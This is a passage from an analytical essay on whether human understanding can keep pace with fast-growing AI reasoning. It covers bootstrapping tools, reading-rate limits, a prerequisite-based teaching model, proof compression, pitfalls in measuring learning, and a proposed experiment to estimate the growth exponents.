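But slow exponential growth is hard to distinguish from a straight line. Growth of 1.5 per cent a year for 70 years raises productivity about 2.8-fold. A straight line between the same two end points is at most about 14 per cent higher, and wars, recessions and changes in measurement can obscure a gap that small. Productivity also depends on much besides knowledge, such as how well firms are run and how fast they adopt inventions.

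All of these studies measure how people produce new ideas, while U measures how well they understand existing ones. Someone reading a proof does not have to search for the argument, so φ could well be higher for understanding than for discovery. But textbooks may be a better guide to U than papers are, and Milojević says the breadth of textbooks and graduate curricula has obviously not grown exponentially. She gives no measurements, but it is hard to believe that physics students today learn a hundred times as much as their predecessors did.

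### Tools that help to build tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave an early account of how people could use tools for thinking to build better ones. He treated a person's language, artefacts, methods and training as parts of one system, so that a better artefact could also change the methods people use. To show how much even simple tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He thought people who could write only this way would use writing very differently. He proposed an approach, later known as bootstrapping, in which a research group would first build tools for its own work and then use them to design the next ones.

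Bootstrapping produces a growth effect only if the gains do not shrink from one round to the next. Suppose a new tool makes its designers 10 per cent more productive. If this helps them find another 1 per cent, then another 0.1 per cent, and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 11 per cent. The Xerox copier was probably such a case. If every round instead brings another 10 per cent, ten rounds make the designers 2.6 times as productive and 50 rounds make them 117 times as productive. Exponential growth over time also requires that the rounds do not keep getting longer.

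Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019), were disappointed that computers had changed thinking less than older tools such as writing. They blamed this partly on economics, because a company pays to invent a better interface but its competitors can copy it. They also built their own tool, an online introduction to quantum computing with questions in the text, which readers answer again at growing intervals to help them remember the material. Remembering definitions frees a reader to think about the argument, but it is only part of understanding.

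In their view, tool-makers learn what is wrong with a tool mainly when people use it for serious work. Matuschak adds in *Groups researching tools for thought need enough capacity to build prototypes* that academic groups usually lack the technical capacity to make software good enough for such work. AI systems that write code could remove much of that obstacle, but they would not shorten the time it takes to find out whether people understood more with the new tool. That step could soon become the slowest part of each round of development.

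The gains from bootstrapping may also go mainly to AI reasoning. METR has found some evidence of such gains at Anthropic, but nobody has comparable evidence of faster human understanding. If φ is 0.3 and β is zero, m would have to double every 5.7 months to match AI reasoning that doubles every four months. If tools that help people also made AI reasoning grow 1.9 times as fast, m would have to double every three months. A tool that speeds up both people and machines can therefore leave people further behind.

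Another objection is that the limit lies in the person, so a better AI tutor would not help someone who stops studying after the first chapter. In *Human Bottlenecks*, Borretti (2026) argues that people overestimate how much AI will change their lives because many have no serious use for it. He says that people who wish for an AI that writes flashcards typically do not use flashcards, and that people who imagine a perfect AI tutor often lack the motivation to study.

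Borretti argues from observation, without measurements, and the argument applies better to casual learners than to experts. Rubinstein began explaining the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within days, so motivation was clearly not the constraint, but even he has limited hours. In the growth equation, motivation and hours are part of c, and a better tool raises neither unless it also makes people want to spend more time learning.

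### Whether better reasoning means better explanations

To explain a proof, a system has to find the main idea, recognise which steps the reader can't fill in herself, and come up with correct examples. A system that can't follow the proof will probably fail at this, so better reasoning should improve explanations, at least up to a point. The work on Alpöge's proof gives some support for this, since Claude helped both produce the proof and shorten it.

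However, a system may become much better at reasoning without becoming much better at explaining. Developers can check a formal proof automatically and use the result to train the next model. To check an explanation equally well, they would need a person to learn from it and then attempt a new problem without help. This can take hours, and testing a second explanation of the same proof requires a different person, because the first has already studied the proof. Readers' ratings are easier to collect, but a reader may like an explanation and still be unable to solve a new problem after reading it.

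Among people, too, finding a proof and explaining it are different abilities. Thurston assumed too much of most readers in his papers on foliations, and a very capable system might similarly skip steps that are routine for it. Tao criticises AI-written proofs for their uneven level of detail, which could also persist however good the proofs became. Developers could presumably correct it, but they would have to work on explanation as a separate goal.

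The improvement would also have to be very large for people to keep pace. If φ is 0.3, β would have to be 0.7. With A doubling every four months, better explanations would have to make people learn 4.3 times as fast after one year and 18 times as fast after two. The tutoring studies found that having a tutor at all improved learning by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

Those studies compared students with and without a tool, which gives an estimate of m but not of β. The same is true of *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, 2026), which found the familiar pattern of similar learning rates among students using AI-generated practice material. This is evidence that AI can produce useful exercises, but β depends on how much faster people learn the same material when a newer model replaces an older one.

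### New representations

Multiplication shows how much a better representation can save. To multiply 4,327 by 2,586 by repeated addition, someone has to write down 4,327 and add it another 2,585 times. Place notation, in which the value of a digit depends on its position, allows a much shorter calculation. Each of the four digits of one number meets each of the four digits of the other, which gives 16 one-digit products:

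| Part of 2,586 | One-digit products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 25,962 |
| 80 | 4 | 346,160 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,163,500 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,654,000 |
| **Sum** | **16** | **11,189,622** |

A person who knows the multiplication table and can carry digits finishes this in a few minutes.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by repeated addition takes up to about 10ⁿ additions, but place notation requires only n² one-digit products. For eight-digit numbers, that is tens of millions of additions compared with 64 products. The speedup from place notation therefore grows with the length of the numbers, rather than being a constant factor.

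Something similar can happen with proofs, as when the argument from norms extends from sums of two squares to other forms. If one idea covers a family of cases, the effort of understanding them hardly grows with their number. In terms of the comprehension gap, the idea reduces A, because people no longer have to follow each case separately. It also lets them do more without the machine.

If the effort of understanding a proof grew only with the logarithm of its length, each doubling of the length would add the same small amount of work. If every large body of machine reasoning could be represented that efficiently, people could keep up with exponential growth for a long time. But much machine reasoning may lack the structure this requires.

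The main objection is that each representation brings its gain only once. After place notation, the next big improvement in multiplication came in 1960, when Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that multiplies two four-digit numbers with nine small products instead of 16. For 1,024-digit numbers, it reduces the number of small products about 18-fold. This saving is useful for computers but tiny compared with the gain from replacing repeated addition with place notation, and people who multiply on paper hardly ever use the method.

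The objection applies fully only when machines move on to new kinds of problem, because a representation that scales better keeps helping as problems of the same kind get larger. If AI reasoning doubled every four months and each new representation made people ten times as fast, people would need a new one about every 13 months to keep up, and each would have to multiply the gains from the previous ones.

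Finding such representations is hard. Matuschak and Nielsen use Hindu-Arabic numerals as an example of a design that required both deep mathematical insight and skill in making things easy to use. AI systems might find new representations much faster than people have, but people would still have to learn them. Fibonacci explained Hindu-Arabic numerals to European merchants in 1202, but Roman numerals remained common in European account books for about three more centuries. With modern schools and AI tutors the switch would surely have been quicker, though children still spend years learning to multiply.

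## Arguments that understanding saturates

Human understanding saturates in the strict sense if it approaches a ceiling that no explanation can raise. It saturates in a weaker sense if it keeps growing by only about the same amount each year. In both cases, if the amount of AI reasoning doubles every few months, the share of it that humans understand falls towards zero.

The case for saturation rests on four claims. People take in information at a limited rate, must learn concepts in a certain order, and have limited time, and some reasoning has no short explanation. All four claims are at least partly true, but they restrict the growth of understanding only if better explanations cannot overcome these limits.

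### How fast people take in information

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. According to Education Progress, the fastest reading is no more than 800 words a minute, even at an optimised print size. For listening, *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which people still understood speech well at up to 275 words a minute.

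The mathematician who follows ten pages of new argument a day needs only about 17 minutes to read them, at 400 words a page, and spends the rest of the day working out what they mean. Even if a tutor made all of that work unnecessary, she could read no more than about 286 pages in eight hours, 29 times as many as before. If AI output doubles every four months, that increase would offset 19 months of growth. Reading at 800 words a minute would raise this to 26 months.

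Neuroscientists have measured the same limit in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. Their simplest case is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. Other activities give similar figures:

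| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The last figure comes from Coupé and colleagues (2019), who found that speakers of languages with less information per syllable compensate by speaking faster. It is three times the figure for listening, probably because Coupé and colleagues accounted only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the estimate of one bit per character also uses longer context. The rates in the table differ by a factor of nine, and growth by that factor takes about 13 months at a four-month doubling time.

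If a person takes in information at a fixed rate, the total grows linearly. At 10 bits a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person takes in about 360 megabytes in a 40-year career. A faster connection to the brain might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) repeats a half-joking prediction by Zheng and Meister that typing through a very advanced brain implant may convey language about as fast as a phone call.

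However, counting bits is not the same as counting ideas. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains, the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The rate therefore measures how quickly people choose between alternatives, and some choices matter far more than others. The psychologist George Miller gave an example in 1956. Most people can repeat only about nine binary digits after hearing them once, but a colleague of his learned to repeat 40 by translating groups of digits into single numbers. The colleague still remembered only a handful of items, but each one contained more information.

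A better representation can do the same for reasoning, as place notation did for arithmetic, but it would have to keep improving. If people take in bits at a constant rate, then to keep pace they need each bit to account for twice as much AI reasoning every four months, and a billion times as much after ten years. Whether that is possible depends on how far reasoning can be compressed, which is the subject of the fourth claim.

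### Concepts that people must learn in order

Someone who has never learned about complex numbers cannot follow a proof that uses their norms, however fast she reads. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models this limit. A learner starts with a set of known concepts, called axioms, and a set of expansion rules. Each rule lists the concepts she needs before she can learn another.

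In one example, two learners both start with counting and want to reach multiplication:

| | Algorithmic learner | Visual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | Counting | Counting |
| First new concept | Addition | Arrays |
| Second new concept | Arrays | Addition |
| Third new concept | Multiplication | Multiplication |

An array is a set of objects arranged in space, such as in rows and columns. Both learners need addition and arrays before they can learn multiplication. But the algorithmic learner can understand arrays only as repeated addition, while the visual learner understands addition by combining arrays.

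In each round of teaching, the teacher sends one signal, such as an explanation or an example, about one concept. If the learner has the prerequisites, she acquires the concept. Otherwise she cannot parse the signal, and it is no more informative to her than noise. Only the visual learner, not the algorithmic one, therefore learns from a lesson on arrays in the first round.

The prerequisite distance, L, is the smallest number of concepts a learner must acquire, in order, to reach the target. For multiplication it is three for both learners. The learner also has to find out which concept the teacher is aiming at, because a lesson on addition could be the whole course or a step towards multiplication. If τ is the number of rounds until she has acquired the target and knows that it is the target, then

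E[τ] ≥ max(E[L], H/C_max)

E stands for the average over the possible targets. H is the learner's initial uncertainty about the target, in bits, and C_max is the most information that one signal can give her. Teaching takes at least as long as acquiring the prerequisites or identifying the target, whichever is slower.

Suppose the algorithmic learner thinks that addition, arrays and multiplication are equally likely targets. Their distances are one, two and three, so E[L] is 2. Her uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If there is one signal for each concept, a single signal can carry that much information once she can parse all three, so H/C_max is 1. The bound is therefore two rounds. The teacher in Taşkesen's example needs two rounds if the target is addition and three if it is arrays or multiplication, an average of 2.7. This average exceeds the bound because the learner may need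 another signal to know that the course is over, for example after learning addition.

The second term of the bound is at most one round if a signal exists for every possible target. If signals also exist for all the prerequisites, an ideal teacher needs at most L + 1 rounds, and no teacher can use fewer than L. A perfect AI tutor could therefore eliminate the rounds that ordinary teachers waste, but it would still need at least L rounds.

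In the model, rephrasing an explanation does not help a learner who lacks the prerequisites. A thousand different explanations of multiplication are all noise to someone who does not know addition. Asking a chatbot for a simpler account of a proof can still help, because a good answer often supplies the missing background, which Taşkesen would count as a signal about a different concept.

Extra teaching achieves nothing unless it covers the full prerequisite distance, which is the number of concepts between a learner and the target. Suppose that distance is five, each round of teaching covers one concept, and a school has 30 rounds for ten learners. Giving every learner three rounds gets nobody to the target, while giving six learners five rounds each gets all six there. Similarly, a research community that spreads its attention thinly over hundreds of machine-written proofs could end up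 unable to use any of them.

The model also limits the benefit of personal instruction. Taşkesen constructs k kinds of learner who can each reach the same target in L rounds, but by routes that share only the start and the end. A common course for all of them takes k(L − 1) + 1 rounds. With five kinds of learner and L = 10, the common course takes 46 rounds, compared with ten for a course designed for one kind.

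If nobody is further than L from the target, this is the worst case. A teacher can always teach each group's prerequisites in turn and then teach the target to everyone at once, and in this model the extra lessons do no harm. Personal instruction is therefore at most k times as fast as the best common course. In the example it is 4.6 times as fast, which would gain about nine months if output doubles every four months.

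### What the teaching model assumes

Taşkesen proves these results about hypothetical learners and does not test them on people. The result most important for saturation, that the number of concepts a learner knows cannot grow faster than the number of rounds, follows directly from the assumption that she acquires at most one concept per round. Liang's model of human effort has the same weakness.

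In the model, knowledge helps later learning only by letting the learner parse more signals. Suppose four possible targets share one prerequisite. Before the learner has it, she can parse only the signal about the prerequisite, and a signal can give her at most 1 bit. Once she has it, she can parse all five signals and the maximum rises to 2.3 bits, but she still learns only one concept per round.

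The length of a round is unspecified. If people who know more finish each round faster, they can learn more concepts per year while still learning at most one at a time, and the feedback exponent φ would be positive. The size of a concept is also unspecified, since the modeller decides whether "addition" is one concept or ten. An expert may take in as one concept what a beginner has to learn as 20.

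The parsing rule is stricter than how people actually learn. A student can copy down a formula she doesn't understand and make sense of it a month later. Taşkesen acknowledges that such stored signals could lower the bound. People can also understand something partly, as experts did with Wiles's proof.

The expansion rules are also fixed. Taşkesen uses them to describe the learner's cognitive architecture, which no teacher can change during a course, and classes any teachable method as a concept. But an additional rule can shorten the route. If the algorithmic learner could go directly from addition to multiplication, as repeated addition, she would no longer need arrays, and her distance would fall from three to two.

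In practice, the shortest known route to understanding a result may be much longer than the shortest one a person's mind allows. Calculus was a research subject in the 17th century, and schools now teach it to teenagers, although human brains have presumably not changed. AI systems could search for shorter routes to their own results and test those routes on readers. As with new representations, β would be positive only while shorter routes were still being found.

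The effect of prerequisite distance, L, on the comprehension gap depends on the kind of reasoning machines produce. If they prove many unrelated results close to what people already know, L stays small and different people can learn different results. L grows if each result builds on the last. An expert who can learn ten concepts a day would need 50 working days to reach results 500 concepts beyond what she knows. If that distance doubled every four months, it would be 32,000 concepts after two years, and someone starting from her present knowledge would need almost 13 years. Adding a second expert would not shorten this, because both would have to learn the same concepts.

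### Limited hours and people

Each generation starts learning from nothing, although the published literature carries over. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise, in which case they have to work with others to solve broad problems.

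Jones tested this on data about inventors. As he had predicted, later inventors were older at their first invention, less likely to switch fields and more likely to work in larger teams. Other causes could contribute to each trend, such as employers who demand more degrees or projects that need more expensive equipment, but all three trends together are harder to explain without a growing burden of knowledge.

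Specialization is also the main way around the limit, since a group can understand far more than any of its members. But the members have to combine what they know. Suppose a problem draws on 12 topics and each researcher studies for eight years. Three people can cover the problem if each topic takes two years to learn. If each topic takes eight years, the problem needs 12 people, and the number of pairs who may have to explain their work to each other rises from three to 66.

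Suppose each pair talks for an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of n people, each has 41 − n hours left for the problem, so the team has n(41 − n). This total is 348 hours for 12 people and peaks at 420 for 20 or 21. A team of 30 has only 330 hours left, fewer than the team of 12. If an AI interpreter halved the time each conversation took, the maximum would be 820 hours, with 40 or 41 people. The interpreter would roughly double both the largest useful team and the hours that team has left, which is again a constant factor.

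Real teams avoid much of this work because not everyone has to talk to everyone else. If a problem splits into parts that barely affect each other, the work of combining them may grow only in proportion to the team's size, but then perhaps nobody understands how the whole works.

Martin Weitzman made a related argument in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like plant varieties bred by crossing existing ones. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. The number of possible ideas soon grows far beyond what anyone can examine. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing them into usable form.

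Weitzman's economy can keep growing exponentially despite this limit. Processing ideas takes resources, and an economy that processes more ideas becomes richer and can spend more on processing. AI systems could also process ideas in this sense, by checking proofs or testing designs. But understanding takes people's time, which does not grow with income in the same way.

Recruiting more people would gain little time. By UNESCO's count, the world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018. If all eight billion people became equally able researchers, there would be about 900 times as many. With AI output doubling every four months, that would gain a little over three years. If everyone also studied for 24 hours a day instead of eight, that would add six months.

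### Reasoning without a short explanation

Most long strings of symbols cannot be compressed much. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter ones, including the empty string, so no code can give each of the eight its own shorter description. In general, there are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2^(n−k) − 1 descriptions more than k digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2^k can have such a description. Among strings of a thousand digits, for example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits with any given code.

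Machine reasoning has to work as an argument, so it can't resemble a random string, which nobody could describe more briefly. A proof uses known theorems, repeats patterns and rules out possibilities for reasons that apply to many cases at once. Most of the first Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, turned out to be unnecessary.

The counting argument is also the wrong test for proofs. A million-page proof may have a very short description, such as "go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that proves this theorem". A computer could in principle recover the whole proof from that description, but a person who reads it learns nothing about why the theorem is true.

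A better argument is that no computable formula can set an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of its statement. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this. So for any computable limit, such as 10ⁿ symbols for a statement of n symbols, some theorems have no proof that short.

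This shows that unavoidably long proofs exist, but not that people will care about many of them. The four-colour theorem may come close to being an example people care about. It states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer checked. Two decades later, a new proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas still needed 633. A mathematician can understand why checking these cases is enough, but perhaps no single idea covers them all.

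The length of the shortest proof also depends on the system it is written in. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some proofs become enormously shorter in a stronger system, even when no rewriting within the original system could shorten them.

### Compression and comprehension

A short proof can still be hard to understand. In the draft philosophy paper *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reject the idea that comprehension is just compression. They compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same observations in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler can predict where Venus will be next month.

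They describe the two cases with a formula. A model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

Here L is the length of a description in bits, not the prerequisite distance. L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of what the model leaves unexplained. Kepler's model captures regularities in how planets move, while the stenographer's captures regularities in how astronomers write. Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Such a model makes compression possible, and they call compression the "shadow" of comprehension.

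Shortening one part of a description can lengthen another. The Sheffer stroke (↑), which means "not both", can express all the usual logical connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". Using it alone reduces the vocabulary to one connective, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). The compact version of the Riemann Hypothesis proof may have a similar drawback, since the more readable version is longer.

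The distinction weakens the argument from incompressibility, because people may understand the structure of an argument whose details nobody can shorten. But it also suggests a more serious obstacle to understanding AI reasoning, which is that a machine could rely on a model that is accurate but far too large for a person to learn. Queloz and Beckmann call this opaque understanding and place many deep learning systems in that category.

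They suggest that human understanding is simple partly for social reasons. People need to show others that they can be trusted and to pass on what they know, and a few clear principles make both easier. A system trained only to predict accurately is under no such pressure. In their formula, the best model minimizes L(D|M) + λL(M), where λ is the weight given to brevity.

In an invented example, one model of a dataset is 500 bits long and leaves 2,000 bits unexplained, while another is 3,000 bits long and leaves 100. If λ, the weight on model length, is 1, the shorter model has the better (lower) total, at 2,500 against 3,100. If λ is 0.1, the longer model is better, at 400 against 2,050. Developers could therefore try to make AI reasoning easier to explain by giving brevity more weight, but in this example they would have to accept 20 times as much unexplained data. How often people would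 face such a choice in practice is unknown, and it probably varies widely between subjects. A theorem may well have a short proof that nobody has found yet, while a model of the weather or of a living cell may need thousands of details to be accurate.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of a ceiling on human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be explained. His argument resembles the fact that a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. If a machine seems to reason beyond human understanding, Deutsch would say that it can differ from people only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with technology.

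The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in 1989. He argued that humans can grasp some things that monkeys cannot, and that other things may be beyond humans. Taşkesen's model allows for this, because a learner can never reach a concept that no chain of rules connects to their axioms. Her example is a person blind from birth, who cannot learn how purple looks. This doesn't contradict Deutsch, whose claim covers only what can be explained. In the model's terms, he claims that everything explicable is a finite prerequisite distance from what people already know. Nobody has proved this or found an explicable idea that people demonstrably cannot learn.

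Deutsch's claim concerns how far understanding can reach, not how fast, so even if he is right, a person may need longer than a career to understand something she is able to understand. Suppose the mathematician can understand every page the machine writes, never dies or forgets, and reads a hundred pages a day in the order the machine writes them. She will eventually understand every page, but she will need about 1,560 years to get through the 57 million pages that the machine writes in its first five years, and her coverage will fall towards zero during that time.

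## Measurements that could tell the models apart

The constant-factor and growth-rate models give different predictions for several things that researchers could measure. The table compares the constant-factor model with two versions of the growth-rate model. A doubles every four months throughout, and the exponents are invented.

| Observation | Constant factor (φ = 0, β = 0) | Growth rate, people fall behind (φ = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Growth rate, people keep pace (φ = 0.3, β = 0.7) |
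|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of log U once everyone uses the tool | Falls towards zero | Settles at one doubling every 14 months | Settles at one doubling every 4 months |
| Time to learn the same material with an explainer one year newer | Unchanged | 34% shorter | 77% shorter |
| Learning speed of someone who understands twice as much | Unchanged | 23% higher | 23% higher |
| Yearly growth of the lag | Approaches 12 months | Approaches 8.6 months | Approaches zero |

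The slope of log U is the growth rate of understanding, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Learning times with newer explainers depend on β, the advantage of people who already know more depends on φ, and the slope and the lag depend on both. The slope and the lag also do little to distinguish a constant-factor tool from saturation, because in both cases the slope falls towards zero and the lag eventually grows by about a year every year. To tell these apart, an observer would have to check whether people still learn as much each year as before.

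### Why short records mislead

Suppose a tool makes its users eight times as fast and spreads through a community over three years. Without the tool, the community comes to understand 100 units a year.

| Year | Readers using the tool | Average m | New understanding, units a year | If the doubling had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 14% | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 43% | 4 | 400 | 400 |
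| 3 | 100% | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 100% | 8 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 100% | 8 | 800 | 6,400 |

For three years the pace of understanding doubles annually, as it would with a growth effect, and then it stays constant. If the community's total understanding, U, started at 144 units, it would also double each year, reaching about 1,150 after three years. Over the following three years, U would grow by 69, 41 and 29 per cent.

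Each reader in this example speeds up at most once. A study that followed individuals could therefore detect the level effect long before the third year, because early adopters would be no faster after a year with the tool than on their first day with it. A study that recorded only the community's total couldn't detect the effect until adoption was complete.

Forecasts of A have the same problem. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's time horizons for 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens until its inflection point and then levels off. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, before the newest models in their data. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But both errors were measured on the horizons themselves, which is what the sigmoid was fitted to,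 while METR had fitted its curve to their logarithms. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, and that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

They also modelled AI capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and step-by-step reasoning, which was added later. Each follows its own sigmoid, so one can keep overall progress going while the other levels off. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which only the exponential keeps rising steeply. The argument later appeared as a conference paper, *Position*, whose full title makes a stronger claim than the fits can support, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

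Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model to come out landed far above the sigmoid. The post accepts that every exponential trend must end but argues that people tend to predict the end too early, as official forecasters repeatedly did with solar power. It suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if AI's rapid progress began seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The rule is only a default for people who know nothing else about the trend, and one new model is weak evidence about a curve's long-run shape.

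The effect of levelling off on the comprehension gap depends on what levels off. If the total stock of AI reasoning stopped growing, people would eventually catch up even in the constant-factor model, provided they did not forget too much. If only yearly output stopped growing, and it stayed above what people can follow, the share of new output they understand would stop falling but the backlog would keep growing.

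### Averages over different learners

Averaging can give a learning curve a shape that no individual learner's curve has. Psychologists long described practice with a power law, in which the time a task takes falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In *The Power Law Repealed*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people and found that an exponential curve fitted the unaveraged data better. Here "exponential" means that the time still to be saved shrinks by the same percentage with each attempt, so the curve approaches a limit rather than growing exponentially.

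Averaging across people can make learning appear to slow down even when each person keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. Suppose two people each start 100 seconds above their best possible time. With every practice session, one cuts her excess by half and the other cuts his by 10 per cent. Their average excess falls by 30 per cent in the first session but by only 10 per cent in the tenth, because the slow learner accounts for a growing share of what remains.

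With exponential growth, pooling has the opposite effect. If one group's understanding grows by 10 per cent a year and another's by 50 per cent, and both start at the same level, their total grows by 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent in the tenth. Someone who saw only the total might infer that φ is above 1, but the growth rate rises because the faster group makes up a growing share of the total. Researchers can avoid both errors by fitting a curve to each learner and then averaging the results.

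Evans, Brown and colleagues point out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that power-law and exponential models of individual learning both assume that improvement slows steadily from the beginning, which is sometimes clearly wrong. They favour an exponential with a delay, in which a person may practise for some time before improving quickly. If a short study of a new explainer ended during the delay, researchers could wrongly conclude that the explainer does not help.

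### The problem of units

Even a long record of individual learners can mislead if its unit changes meaning partway through. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also better predicted results on held-out tasks.

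They don't dispute that the time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis compares that curve with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises in a nearly straight line. He thinks the two show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale when people's test scores are plotted, as the odds and accuracy of students using tutoring software showed.

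Of the four observations, the lag is the least affected by the choice of scale for A and U, because it compares dates. If researchers replaced both A and U with their squares, coverage of 50 per cent would become 25 per cent, but the lag would not change, since A would still have passed U's current level on the same day.

The exponents change with the unit. Squaring both quantities would turn a φ of 0.3 into 0.65 and a β of 0.2 into 0.1, but their sum would stay below 1, as it would with any other power. Whether people keep pace is therefore a more robust finding than the value of either exponent, as long as researchers measure A and U in the same unit.

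Sharing a unit does not make two quantities comparable if they are of different kinds. In *The Cognitive Divergence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) compares AI context windows with a measure of human reading. A context window is the most text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It grew from 512 tokens in 2017 to two million in 2026. Eliav estimates that people's "effective context span" fell from about 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026, which makes the AI figure for 2026 1,111 times the human one.

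The human figure for 2026 is the product of three numbers:

284 seconds of reading × 5.28 tokens a second × 1.2 ≈ 1,800 tokens

Only the reading speed, taken from Brysbaert's review, was measured directly. Eliav estimates that an office worker reads one document for 284 seconds before giving it up. He bases this on recordings of how long people stay on one screen, but those recordings end in 2020, and the times had levelled off at 47 seconds by then. The factor of 1.2 accounts for rereading, and he assumes it was 2.0 in 2004. With his 2020 reading-time figure of about 600 seconds and the 2004 factor of 2.0, the span would be about 6,300 tokens and the ratio about 316.

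The growth rate on the AI side also looks wrong. Eliav reports a doubling time of about 14 months, which would multiply the context window by only about 200 in nine years, but his own start and end points imply a factor of 3,906 and a doubling time of nine months.

Comparing context windows with human reading spans would not measure the comprehension gap, even with more accurate numbers. A context window limits how much a model can read, not how much argument it produces. The human span describes a typical reading session and doesn't measure what someone understands afterwards. A mathematician may read for five minutes at a time and still master a long proof over a year. Eliav acknowledges that he compares a machine's maximum with a person's average. He also concedes that his argument is partly circular, since he attributes part of the decline after 2020 to AI and then uses that decline to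 measure the gap that AI creates.

Eliav suggests in the paper that as AI improves, people delegate easier and easier tasks, practise less and become less able to do the work themselves. If so, β could be negative. He says no study has tested this by following the same people through several years of AI use.

### What else could look like faster learning

Several changes can make understanding appear to grow faster when no one is learning any faster, or hide real improvement:

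- More people may start reading in a field, which raises the total even if each of them learns at the old speed.
- People may study for longer. A tutor that is pleasant to use might raise study time from two hours a day to three, which increases c by half and leaves m where it was.
- Readers may choose easier material. Suppose easy proofs take two hours and hard ones ten. If the share of easy proofs rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the average falls from 8.4 hours to 3.6, a 2.3-fold speedup, although every proof takes as long as before.
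- Tests may have a ceiling, which can hide the benefit of a better explainer as well as that of prior knowledge. Both exponents then look too small.
- The machine may supply the answers. If learners can use it during the test, their scores will rise with every new model, whatever they have learned.

Researchers can correct for extra readers and hours if they record them. It is harder to correct afterward for easier material, because readers choose what to read partly by how well the tool explains it. An experiment can avoid this problem by setting the reading material in advance.

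### A proposed experiment

The following design would estimate both exponents. It is a proposal, and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. Researchers choose a set of recent machine-written proofs that none of the explainers saw in training.
2. They recruit learners with different prior knowledge and test what each already understands. They also teach a random half of them some background that does not itself appear in the final test.
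3. They randomly assign each learner an explainer from one of several model generations, released over at least two years. Everybody studies the same proofs for ten hours.
4. A month later, the learners take a test without any AI help. The problems require them to use the arguments in new cases, and some are so hard that nobody gets full marks.

The delay reduces the influence of short-lived memories, and the new cases test whether learners can adapt an argument. The background lessons are assigned at random because people who already know more may also be more motivated or better at studying. If learners who received the lessons learn the new proofs faster, the background knowledge is the likely cause.

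Learning speed is what a learner has gained by the final test, in the same units as A, divided by her hours of study. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

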